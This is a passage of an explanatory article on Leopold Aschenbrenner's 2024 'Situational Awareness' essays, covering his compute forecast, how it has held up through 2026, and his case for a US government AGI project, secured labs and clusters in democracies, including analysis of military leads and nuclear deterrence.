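# The 2024 "Situational Awareness" proposals for a government AGI project, locked-down AI labs and data centers in democracies

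## The 2024 essay series and its forecast

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays about the near future of artificial intelligence (AI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it in June 2024. He forecast that by about 2027 AI systems would be able to do the work of the people who build them, and that machines far more capable than any person would follow before 2030. He concluded that the US government would have to take charge of the most advanced AI work, that the companies doing it (usually called labs) needed far stronger protection against spies, and that the largest data centers belonged in democratic countries. The essays became required reading in Silicon Valley, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), a CNBC account of the investment firm he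 later founded.

### The author and his dismissal from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner started at Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, aged nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He worked at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where he helped its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, run a charity. Later he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves.

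OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that he was fired over an alleged leak, though it was unclear what he was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarized. He said he had written an internal memo describing OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and methods. By his account, a major security incident occurred at the company a few weeks later, after which he sent the memo to some board members and received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI fired him some months later over a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI said the document contained sensitive information, while Aschenbrenner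 said the passage at issue was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028. He maintains that the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired instead of given a second warning.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied that he lost his job because of the concerns he raised internally and with the board, according to a statement carried by NDTV. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and the public record does not show which is right. Neither side disputes that he complained about security within the company before he wrote about it publicly.

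### What the series contains

The first chapter extrapolates recent progress in AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the second extends this to superintelligence. The next four cover problems Aschenbrenner expects: building the data centers, protecting the labs, controlling systems smarter than their makers, and staying ahead of China. A chapter on government involvement then combines these topics.

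Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI is more demanding than some others. He means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he expects such a system to be able to do nearly any job that people can do remotely. Superintelligence is AI much smarter than humans. The *intelligence explosion* is the step from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI can do AI research, a lab can run millions of artificial researchers at once, and they might make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less. Much of the urgency in the series comes from this step, since it puts superintelligence very soon after AGI.

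A trained AI model is a file of numbers called *weights*, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Labs also hold *algorithmic secrets*, unpublished methods for producing a better model with the same computing power. They train and run their models on *clusters*, large groups of specialized chips in one or more linked data centers.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner bases the forecast on a method he calls "counting the OOMs", which he sets out in the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The scale is logarithmic, so a threefold increase is about half an OOM and a hundredfold increase is two.

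He counts growth in *effective compute*, which combines two quantities. One is the raw computing power that goes into training a model. The other is algorithmic efficiency: if a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing, it is worth as much as ten times more hardware. Effective compute is the product of the two, so on a logarithmic scale the growth rates simply add:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(computing power) + log₁₀(algorithmic efficiency)

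"Situational Awareness" uses a growth rate for computing power of about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It uses about the same rate for algorithmic efficiency. The best data on algorithms come from image recognition, where efficiency improved at that pace from 2012 to 2021. Estimates for language models agree, with wider error bars. Together, the two rates add up to one OOM, a tenfold increase, every year.

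He then calibrates the scale against OpenAI's models. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing as GPT-2 did in 2019, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs more. Better algorithms add 1 to 2 OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore another jump of the same size. That would take models from the level of a smart high-school student to something like that of an expert with a doctorate.

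"Situational Awareness" calls 2 further orders of magnitude (OOMs) of raw computing by the end of 2027 very likely and 3 merely plausible, and its central estimate for algorithmic gains is 2. Its best guess of 5 OOMs in total is therefore a little bolder than it looks, because it requires the more ambitious hardware case, a single cluster costing $100 billion or more.

Aschenbrenner's third source of progress, which does not fit on the scale, is *unhobbling*, which means removing obvious handicaps that prevent a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include giving a model tools and letting it work through a problem step by step instead of answering immediately. He cites results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on tasks that a model must carry out by itself. The base GPT-4 model completed 5% of them, the released version 20%, and a version with better training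 and supporting software nearly 40%. He expected three further improvements to turn the chatbot into what he calls a drop-in remote worker. The model would absorb a company's documents as a new employee does, operate a computer as a person does, and think for much longer. In 2024 a model could use a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of coherent reasoning, which he equates to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months.

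The forecast depends on judgments that are harder to make than its arithmetic. The trends might not continue, and even if they do, five more orders of magnitude of effective compute might not produce a jump in ability comparable to the last one, or one large enough for a model to do AI research. Aschenbrenner supports these judgments with an analogy to schoolchildren that he calls highly imperfect. He also acknowledges the largest technical risk, which is that labs were running out of internet text to train on, and repeating the same text stops helping after about sixteen passes. He saw "a very real chance things stall out" if nobody found a way around this, but guessed that the labs would.

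An addendum explains why he focuses on the 2020s. Spending on a single cluster can rise from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion only once, and after that it can grow no faster than the economy. The gains from tailoring chips to AI are also limited. He expects progress of about 10 orders of magnitude in the 2020s and much slower progress afterward. On this view, if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it may be a long way off.

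### Clusters, dates and prescriptions

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner estimates the buildings and power plants that the trend in computing power would require. He measures computing power in H100s, the leading AI chip at the time, made by Nvidia, and assumes roughly one kilowatt for each.

| Year | Size in H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
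| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

These are the largest individual training clusters. He projected that total annual AI investment worldwide would grow more slowly, doubling each year from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion by 2027. He thought a cluster costing around $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if AGI turned out to be harder than he expected.

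His political dates follow the technical ones. AGI comes around 2027, "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence before the decade is out. The three prescriptions are these:

- The US government should lead the development of superintelligence through a national effort, which he calls The Project and which might take the form of anything from defense contracts to outright nationalization.
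- AI labs should protect their weights and algorithmic secrets well enough to withstand the full force of a foreign intelligence service.
- The largest clusters should stand in the United States or in close democratic allies.

The first prescription, a government AGI project, is also a prediction. In *IV. The Project* Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, that the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not. Yet the same chapter argues at length that it should, and calls The Project the only sane option. The prediction and the recommendation need separate tests, because whether the government steps in doesn't settle whether it should. The second prescription, locking down the labs, came with a deadline. He warned that without better security, labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's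 "Situational Awareness"* (2024) singled out this warning in its summary.

### An early critique

Two months after the series appeared, Kannegieter (2024) criticized several parts of the forecast in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. He first disputed its starting level. GPT-4 could beat most high-school students in an exam, but language models of the time also invented court cases and recommended glue for thickening pizza sauce, mistakes few teenagers would make. He argued that machines and humans have different strengths and weaknesses, and that plotting their abilities on one axis conceals this.

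Kannegieter's second, more fundamental objection was that language models match patterns in their training data and cannot reason about anything truly new, while AI research consists largely of novel situations. He cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorization, on which the best model at the time scored 43% and humans averaged 84%. He added that high-quality training text might run out around 2028, that much expertise has never been written down, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He argued that unhobbling would not help with any of these problems, because a model that cannot tell good information from bad will not improve by gaining access to more information.

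Later results count against the claim about reasoning. Within months of the article, OpenAI released o1, the first of a line of models trained to think at length before answering, much as Aschenbrenner had anticipated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder version of the puzzles, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The points about reliability and unrecorded expertise are harder to dismiss, because puzzles with checkable answers do not test them.

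Kannegieter also objected that Aschenbrenner concedes "the error bars are large" but then writes as if they were small. This matters because a government that believes it has three years may accept measures it would never consider if it believed it had ten, such as nationalizing labs or shutting out foreign researchers. Kannegieter noted that surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would automate AI research by 2060.

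### The forecast against the record

By December 2026 enough of the dates have passed for a check.

The cluster forecast has held up well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest operating AI data center, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment in September 2026. That figure excludes cooling, so the whole site draws more. A data center can also serve customers, so it is not exactly equivalent to a training cluster. The evidence on total investment is a looser comparison. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, who writes that spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the entire US defense budget, as Aschenbrenner said it would by 2027. That budget is well above the $500 billion in Aschenbrenner's table for 2026.

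In what he called a very naive extrapolation, Aschenbrenner forecast that a big technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival, had annualized revenue of $81 billion in October. Revenue is therefore a few months behind the forecast, a small error for an extrapolation that started from a company with revenue of $2 billion.

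Aschenbrenner forecast that by the end of 2027 AI would work like a remote employee, able to spend weeks on a large project and finish it unaided. The nearest measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued through December 2027, the horizon would reach roughly 330 hours, or eight working weeks. But these are mostly software tasks, and most firms would not keep an employee who failed at half of his assignments.

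| Forecast in the series | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster of about 1 GW in 2026 | 946 MW for computing equipment at the largest data center | Met |
| AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Spending comparable to the US defense budget | Met for 2026; 2027 not yet due |
| A big technology company with $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026 | Anthropic at $81 billion in October | Missed, narrowly |
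| AI agents that work alone for weeks by the end of 2027 | METR time horizon of up to 27 hours, at 50% success | Not yet due |
| AGI around 2027; a government project by 2027 or 2028; superintelligence by 2030 | Labs remain separate private companies | Not yet due |

So far, the political forecasts look weaker than the technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog essay that reviews the predictions in detail, found that most of those about technology and infrastructure were fulfilled or on course by May 2026. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coalition, and US controls on chip exports had loosened, although Aschenbrenner had expected them to tighten. The essay treats this verdict as provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2028 and beyond.

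### The fund and the November 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the forecast. In August 2024 Kannegieter pointed out that he was already raising millions for an investment fund based on its thesis. According to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026), the fund, also named Situational Awareness, began with just over $100 million and passed $4 billion by the start of 2026. It peaked at $45 billion in July 2026. Then semiconductor stocks fell, the banks that had lent to the fund demanded more cash, and it had to sell its leveraged stock holdings to the rival firm Citadel at a discount. The estimated loss was $30 billion (Lutz, 2026, *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*). Borrowing and bad timing explain most of the loss, so it is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right.

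He benefits financially from being believed, since the fund gains when investors come to share his expectations. It is less clear that he would gain from a government project, because the fund's largest private holding is a stake in Anthropic, where his wife is chief of staff to the chief executive. A state takeover of the labs could easily make that stake worth less.

In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner moved his forecast dates earlier. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that he also disclosed a 65% loss for the third quarter, though the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September. He predicts that Claude will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027, and he expects an automated researcher better than any human by the end of that year. According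 to 凤凰网, he admits that the curve behind the Claude dates is a hypothesis and was not fitted to data.

There is better evidence for the underlying claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The Tencent reporter 晓静 (2026) notes in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks. METR put the rate by October 2026 at 1.9 times the earlier one and attributed about four-fifths of the speedup to AI assistance. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms are now improving two to three times as fast as before. His fund's model projects that 2027 will bring between two and six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. The intelligence explosion in the 2024 essays required ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. By his own numbers, the feedback loop has started but would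 have to become several times stronger to produce that explosion, on which the rest of his argument depends.

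## How the prescriptions follow from the forecast

A forecast of rapid progress in AI does not by itself call for a national project, guarded laboratories or domestic data centers. Aschenbrenner reaches these with further claims about armies, spies and companies, which he spreads over several chapters. In order, the argument runs:

1. AGI arrives within a few years, by his best guess around 2027.
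2. AGI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year, or a few years at most.
3. A country that leads in superintelligence by two years, or perhaps by only a few months, gains decisive military power over the others.
4. A rival can wipe out that lead by stealing weights or algorithmic secrets, or by building larger clusters.
5. Private companies cannot prevent this on their own.
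6. The state must therefore take charge of development, lock down the labs and keep the largest clusters at home or with close allies.

### What depends on what

The three prescriptions depend on the five premises to different degrees, so a reader can reject one premise and still accept part of the program.

| If this is false | Government project | State-proof security | Clusters in democracies |
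|---|---|---|---|
| AGI comes within years | No reason to start now | Ordinary protection against industrial spies is enough for now | Mainly a commercial question |
| AGI automates AI research | Regulation may do instead | Useful, less urgent | Useful, less urgent |
| A short lead is militarily decisive | Loses its main reason | Stands, because terrorists could misuse a stolen model | Much weaker |
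| Rivals can take the lead | Loses the argument from security | Loses the argument from the race | Loses the argument from theft |
| Companies cannot prevent this | Loses the claim that only the state can do it | Stands, but companies could provide it | Stands, but companies could choose the sites |

Security is the strongest of the prescriptions. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner defends it mostly by pointing to China, but he also warns that a terrorist group that steals a model can use it without any of its safeguards. That danger doesn't depend on a race, so even someone who dismisses his military claims has a reason to want the weights secured.

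The government project is the proposal most vulnerable to errors in the forecast, because it depends on every premise in the list and on the unstated premise that the state would do the job better than the companies. Aschenbrenner admits in Situational Awareness that he is not confident a government project would be competent. He also says regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so without an intelligence explosion most of his case for the project no longer holds. He could still argue that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, but this assumes that superintelligence is one.

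*The AI guys meet national security* (2024), an early critique, found a different argument for government involvement in the same essays. In this version, the government first gets involved because clusters worth trillions of dollars need public money or coordination, and the arms race follows. That argument looks weaker now than it did in 2024, since companies and their investors have so far paid for the clusters themselves. The critique also doubted that permits, environmental rules and partisan quarrels would disappear as obstacles by 2027, as the plan seems to require.

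The argument needs all five premises to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Even a one-in-three chance of losing a contest for survival would justify a lot of preparation, but it justifies cheap, reversible measures more easily than taking over an industry.

### The Gulf War analogy

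Aschenbrenner's premise about military power turns a commercial race into a contest for survival. He argues in Situational Awareness that a country can make up elsewhere for falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, but not for falling behind in superintelligence. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, which would normally require an attacker to bring three to five times as many soldiers. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers, yet won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

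Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's lopsided victory in the Gulf War to a lead of 20 to 30 years in ordinary military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of technology per calendar year, a lead of two to three years would equal the Gulf War gap. A two-month lead would equal less than two years of technology, and armies that far apart have often fought on roughly equal terms. The analogy therefore supports his claim that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be decisive, but not his further claim that months might be enough, for which he has a separate argument about hacking.

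The Gulf War comparison also leaves out that the coalition's better weapons were already in the field, with crews who had trained on them for years. A lead in superintelligence is at first a lead in designs, and the weapons would still have to be built and crews trained to use them.

### What a lead is worth

The gap between a leader and a rival depends on how fast the leader is moving. If effective compute grows by *g* OOMs a year and the rival is *L* years behind on the same path, the leader has more of it by a factor of

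10^(*g* × *L*)

At the series' pace of 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a two-year lead is a factor of 100 and a two-month lead is a factor of about 1.5 (10 to the power of one-sixth). Measured in OOMs, the two-year lead is less than half of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the two-month lead is about a thirtieth of it.

Software may be improving faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, against roughly threefold in the series. If computing power adds another half an order of magnitude a year, that interval means a two-year lead even at today's pace could amount to anywhere from 40 to 25,000 times as much effective compute.

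An intelligence explosion would change the result far more. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5 OOMs in a single year comes from the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* in Situational Awareness. He supposes that tens of millions of chips, each renting for about a dollar an hour, together produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match the thinking of nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if the lab reserves half of them for experiments. He expects perhaps a million times more research labor to speed up progress only tenfold, because the automated researchers would still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Algorithmic progress usually adds half an OOM a year, so a tenfold speedup would add 5.

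*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a similar total with a smaller workforce. It starts with the equivalent of a million excellent human researchers, and its median guess is 6 orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation.

| Pace | OOMs a year | Two-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
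| Trend in the series | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Redwood Research, recent pace | 1.2 | 1.6 | 16 | 250 |
| Epoch AI's guess for software, plus 0.5 for computing power | 1.5 | 1.8 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Explosion in the series | 5 | 7 | 100,000 | No estimate |
| Redwood Research, first year after full automation | 6 | 10 | 1 million | No estimate |

The two estimates for an intelligence explosion cover only one year, and doubling them to cover a second would be a mistake because algorithms cannot improve without limit. Aschenbrenner considers another 25 orders of magnitude impossible.

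In the middle of the intelligence explosion, a two-month lead would amount to a tenfold advantage. By Redwood Research's admittedly speculative conversion, that could mean three times as many AI workers, each 25% faster and about 1.2 standard deviations better, measured against the spread of ability within a human profession. This would be valuable to a lab but would not obviously be enough to win a war. A one-year lead would matter far more, because the leader would have about four billion worker-equivalents, each well beyond the best humans, while its rival was only beginning.

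The gap is wide only while the intelligence explosion lasts. Once the leader slows down, a rival two months behind reaches the same level two months later, unless the leader has used the time to stop it. A short lead could therefore be decisive only if the leader used it very quickly.

The intelligence explosion may not happen. Aschenbrenner finds one objection, from his friend James Bradbury, the most compelling. Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading models if extra research labor speeds up progress so much. His answer was that they lack computing power, and that millions of artificial researchers would soon lack it too. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on the wrong problems and did not know the labs' methods. According to Epoch AI, the dispute is about a single quantity, the return on research effort. Progress keeps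 accelerating if the return is above 1, and the acceleration dies out if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides. Aschenbrenner also offers a slower scenario, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, 3 times in 2027–28 and 10 times in 2028–29.

### Nuclear deterrence

Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons. A country that could still destroy its attacker's cities after a surprise attack has a *second-strike capability*, and does not need to match the attacker's conventional forces. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would take this capability away. He suggests in Situational Awareness that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, that millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming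 missile. He adds that entirely new kinds of technology might also defeat a nuclear deterrent, which is possible but can't be assessed because he doesn't specify them.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the rest in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. They began by saying that an attacker must destroy every submarine, launcher and silo at almost the same moment, cut the links through which leaders give orders, or shoot down whatever survives. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

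Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the searcher would need an enormous number of underwater drones, some of them in hostile waters, and the defender could jam the drones' signals or play recordings of a submarine underwater. Winter-Levy cited the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

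Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can process, and AI could shrink the area that an attacker must search and bomb. But netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving are simple countermeasures that a country can afford even if its AI is far behind.

Missile defense would have to intercept whatever got through. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Cutting off a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order it, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter to trigger it automatically.

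Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the other side and argues from cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defense is uneconomical. If a country's AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defense would become cheaper than attack. The country could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks would reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make such a strike politically conceivable.

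Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration takes 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still take 31–51% of the original spending, so costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that this is possible because engineering and testing account for much of the price of components. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Savings that large are plausible for specialized instruments made in small batches, but less so for metal and fuel.

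Pimpale's dates are a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner, because the leader's advantage would have to last for years. Pimpale expects the savings by the mid-2030s, and the leader would then have to build and launch everything in full view of its rival.

The word "decisive" also needs a definition, which Aschenbrenner does not give. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses a strict one, under which a state has a decisive advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Winter-Levy described two views of how much damage is unacceptable. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90% of an enemy's warheads is pointless, since the other 10% would devastate the attacker. American policy has long favored limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the second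 view is right, better AI could weaken deterrence gradually, well before any state could be sure of destroying every enemy warhead.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that Aschenbrenner's scenario is possible. They told 80,000 Hours that it depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. A rival would notice a sea full of sensors, but it might not notice that an American system had learned to locate its launchers from data the United States already held. Even then, a president would have to risk the country on a plan that nobody could test. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, concludes similarly that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union did and never used it against its rival.

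Deterrence would therefore probably survive a lead of months but might not survive one of ten years. A two-year lead is closer to the safe end, because the large systems that could threaten submarines take longer than that to build. Trying to escape deterrence is dangerous in any case, because a country that expects to lose its second-strike capability has reason to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert or to attack the leader's clusters while it still can. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for first strikes would be tremendous.

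### Adoption and production

A new weapon also has to reach soldiers who know how to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the view that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and might automate AI research, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on its capabilities. Armies seem a good example, because they have long procurement cycles and tend to write doctrine before making changes.

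Recent events fit this badly, at least for software. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in Lawfare argued that AI is not spreading through the military as it does through private business. On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a national security risk for limiting military use of its models. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as they began operations in Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through a Palantir targeting system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Office work has changed quickly too. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), the Pentagon's internal AI platform reached 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defense workforce, in about six months.

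All of this runs on computers the armed forces already had. But GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* concludes that wider adoption could prove difficult, above all in physical systems. The paper, by a former Army aviation officer who interviewed American and Ukrainian military experts, uses autonomous drones as its test case. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner concedes that robotics might cause a few years of delay while engineers test machines in the real world and build the first factories.

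If both sides need the same amount of time to turn superintelligence into new weapons, the leader will still get them first. But if that time is longer than the lead, the rival will have its own superintelligence before the leader's new weapons exist, and can use it to prepare. Factories would then matter as much as models, which would be a problem for the United States if Aschenbrenner is right that China builds faster.

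### Could hacking alone be enough?

Aschenbrenner's answer to the delays is that the first superintelligences might not need new hardware. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that "superhuman hacking abilities" could shut down a military with older technology before the new systems were widely used. Of his mechanisms, only this one clearly fits within a lead of months, because it needs no mines, factories or launch sites, and the armed forces have just shown that they can adopt new software quickly.

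Winter-Levy agrees that computer networks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. He told 80,000 Hours that these networks are probably among the best protected a state has, with duplicate systems that run different software and sometimes use no digital technology at all. An intruder would need to stay inside them for a long time, and being discovered could start a war. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real target. He thinks a cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for strikes on submarines and launchers, but the attacker would still have to find them.

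Even Pimpale, who believes a disarming strike could become feasible, thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright. He expects attacks on software weaknesses like those Anthropic's Mythos model has found to confuse or slow the systems instead. A country with a lead in hacking might still defeat one without nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, it could cripple the conventional forces and the electricity grid, but the victim would still have its warheads and would now have a reason to use them.

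If a short lead in AI would give a country an advantage through hacking, anyone who stole the model weights would need only chips to gain the same ability. That strengthens the case for guarding the labs and for fixing weak domestic networks before a rival exploits them. It gives less support to a wartime industrial program of drones and interceptors, which would take years to produce results.

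## What a government AGI project could mean

Aschenbrenner describes a government effort that is looser than a state laboratory with researchers on the military payroll, and in places it comes close to an ordinary defense contract. His name for it, The Project, suggests such a laboratory because it recalls the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

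### Aschenbrenner's version

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that The Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though he says it might. He expects the government to deal with the labs roughly as the Defense Department deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build aircraft to its orders. Defense contracts could create a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud-computing companies and the government. Western labs would merge into this effort "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks and also applies to the commitments AI labs made to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. All this would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

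Aschenbrenner wants Congress to act as a check on the project as well as fund it. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm this project's key officials. He also notes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished weapon. By that standard, his proposal would leave an unusual amount in private hands.

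Companies would get the civilian uses later. Boeing built the B-29 bomber during the war and the B-47 and B-52 after it, then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner expects AI to develop similarly, with the government keeping the military uses and a free market in everything else once the world has stabilized. He doesn't say how to tell when that has happened. This matters more now than it may have in 2024, because the labs now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from customers who would not want to wait.

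"Situational Awareness" also leaves open who would own the merged lab's weights, what its shareholders would receive, and what would happen to a lab that declined to join.

### Is the Project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner supports his prediction by comparing AI to Covid and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, but the committee that followed gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. American officials then spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the same long delay and sudden rush with AI. A frightening demonstration,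 such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, might set off the rush, and so might the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs.

These cases show that governments can move fast when frightened, but not that they take over every technology that matters for defense. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the example of electricity, which every tank and missile factory needs. Private inventors developed and spread it, and the state remained a customer. The essay makes the same point about explosives, steel, computing and the internet. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence, unlike electricity, is itself a weapon. That answer depends heavily on his military premise, which is the most doubtful part of his argument. The two sides are also closer than they sound, because the government is only a customer of Boeing's too, though it controls who else may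 buy the company's fighters.

"Situational Awareness" predicts a government AGI project, which it calls The Project, and separately argues for one. It argues that only the state can keep out the best spies, hold legitimate command over such a weapon, and slow the work down for safety when competition would not allow it. It connects the two claims by arguing that if a government project is coming anyway, it had better come early, because securing the labs will take a couple of years. This is reasonable for security but less so for the project's structure, which officials who start early will have to settle when they know least about the technology.

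A prediction of a government project "in some form" is very hard to get wrong, so a stricter test is more useful. The Project exists if the government decides what the leading labs train and when, those labs work as a single team, and Congress pays for it.

### From regulation to seizure

People use the word "nationalization" for very different things, and it can hide as much as it explains, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns. The main instruments, from the mildest legal intrusion to the most severe, are these:

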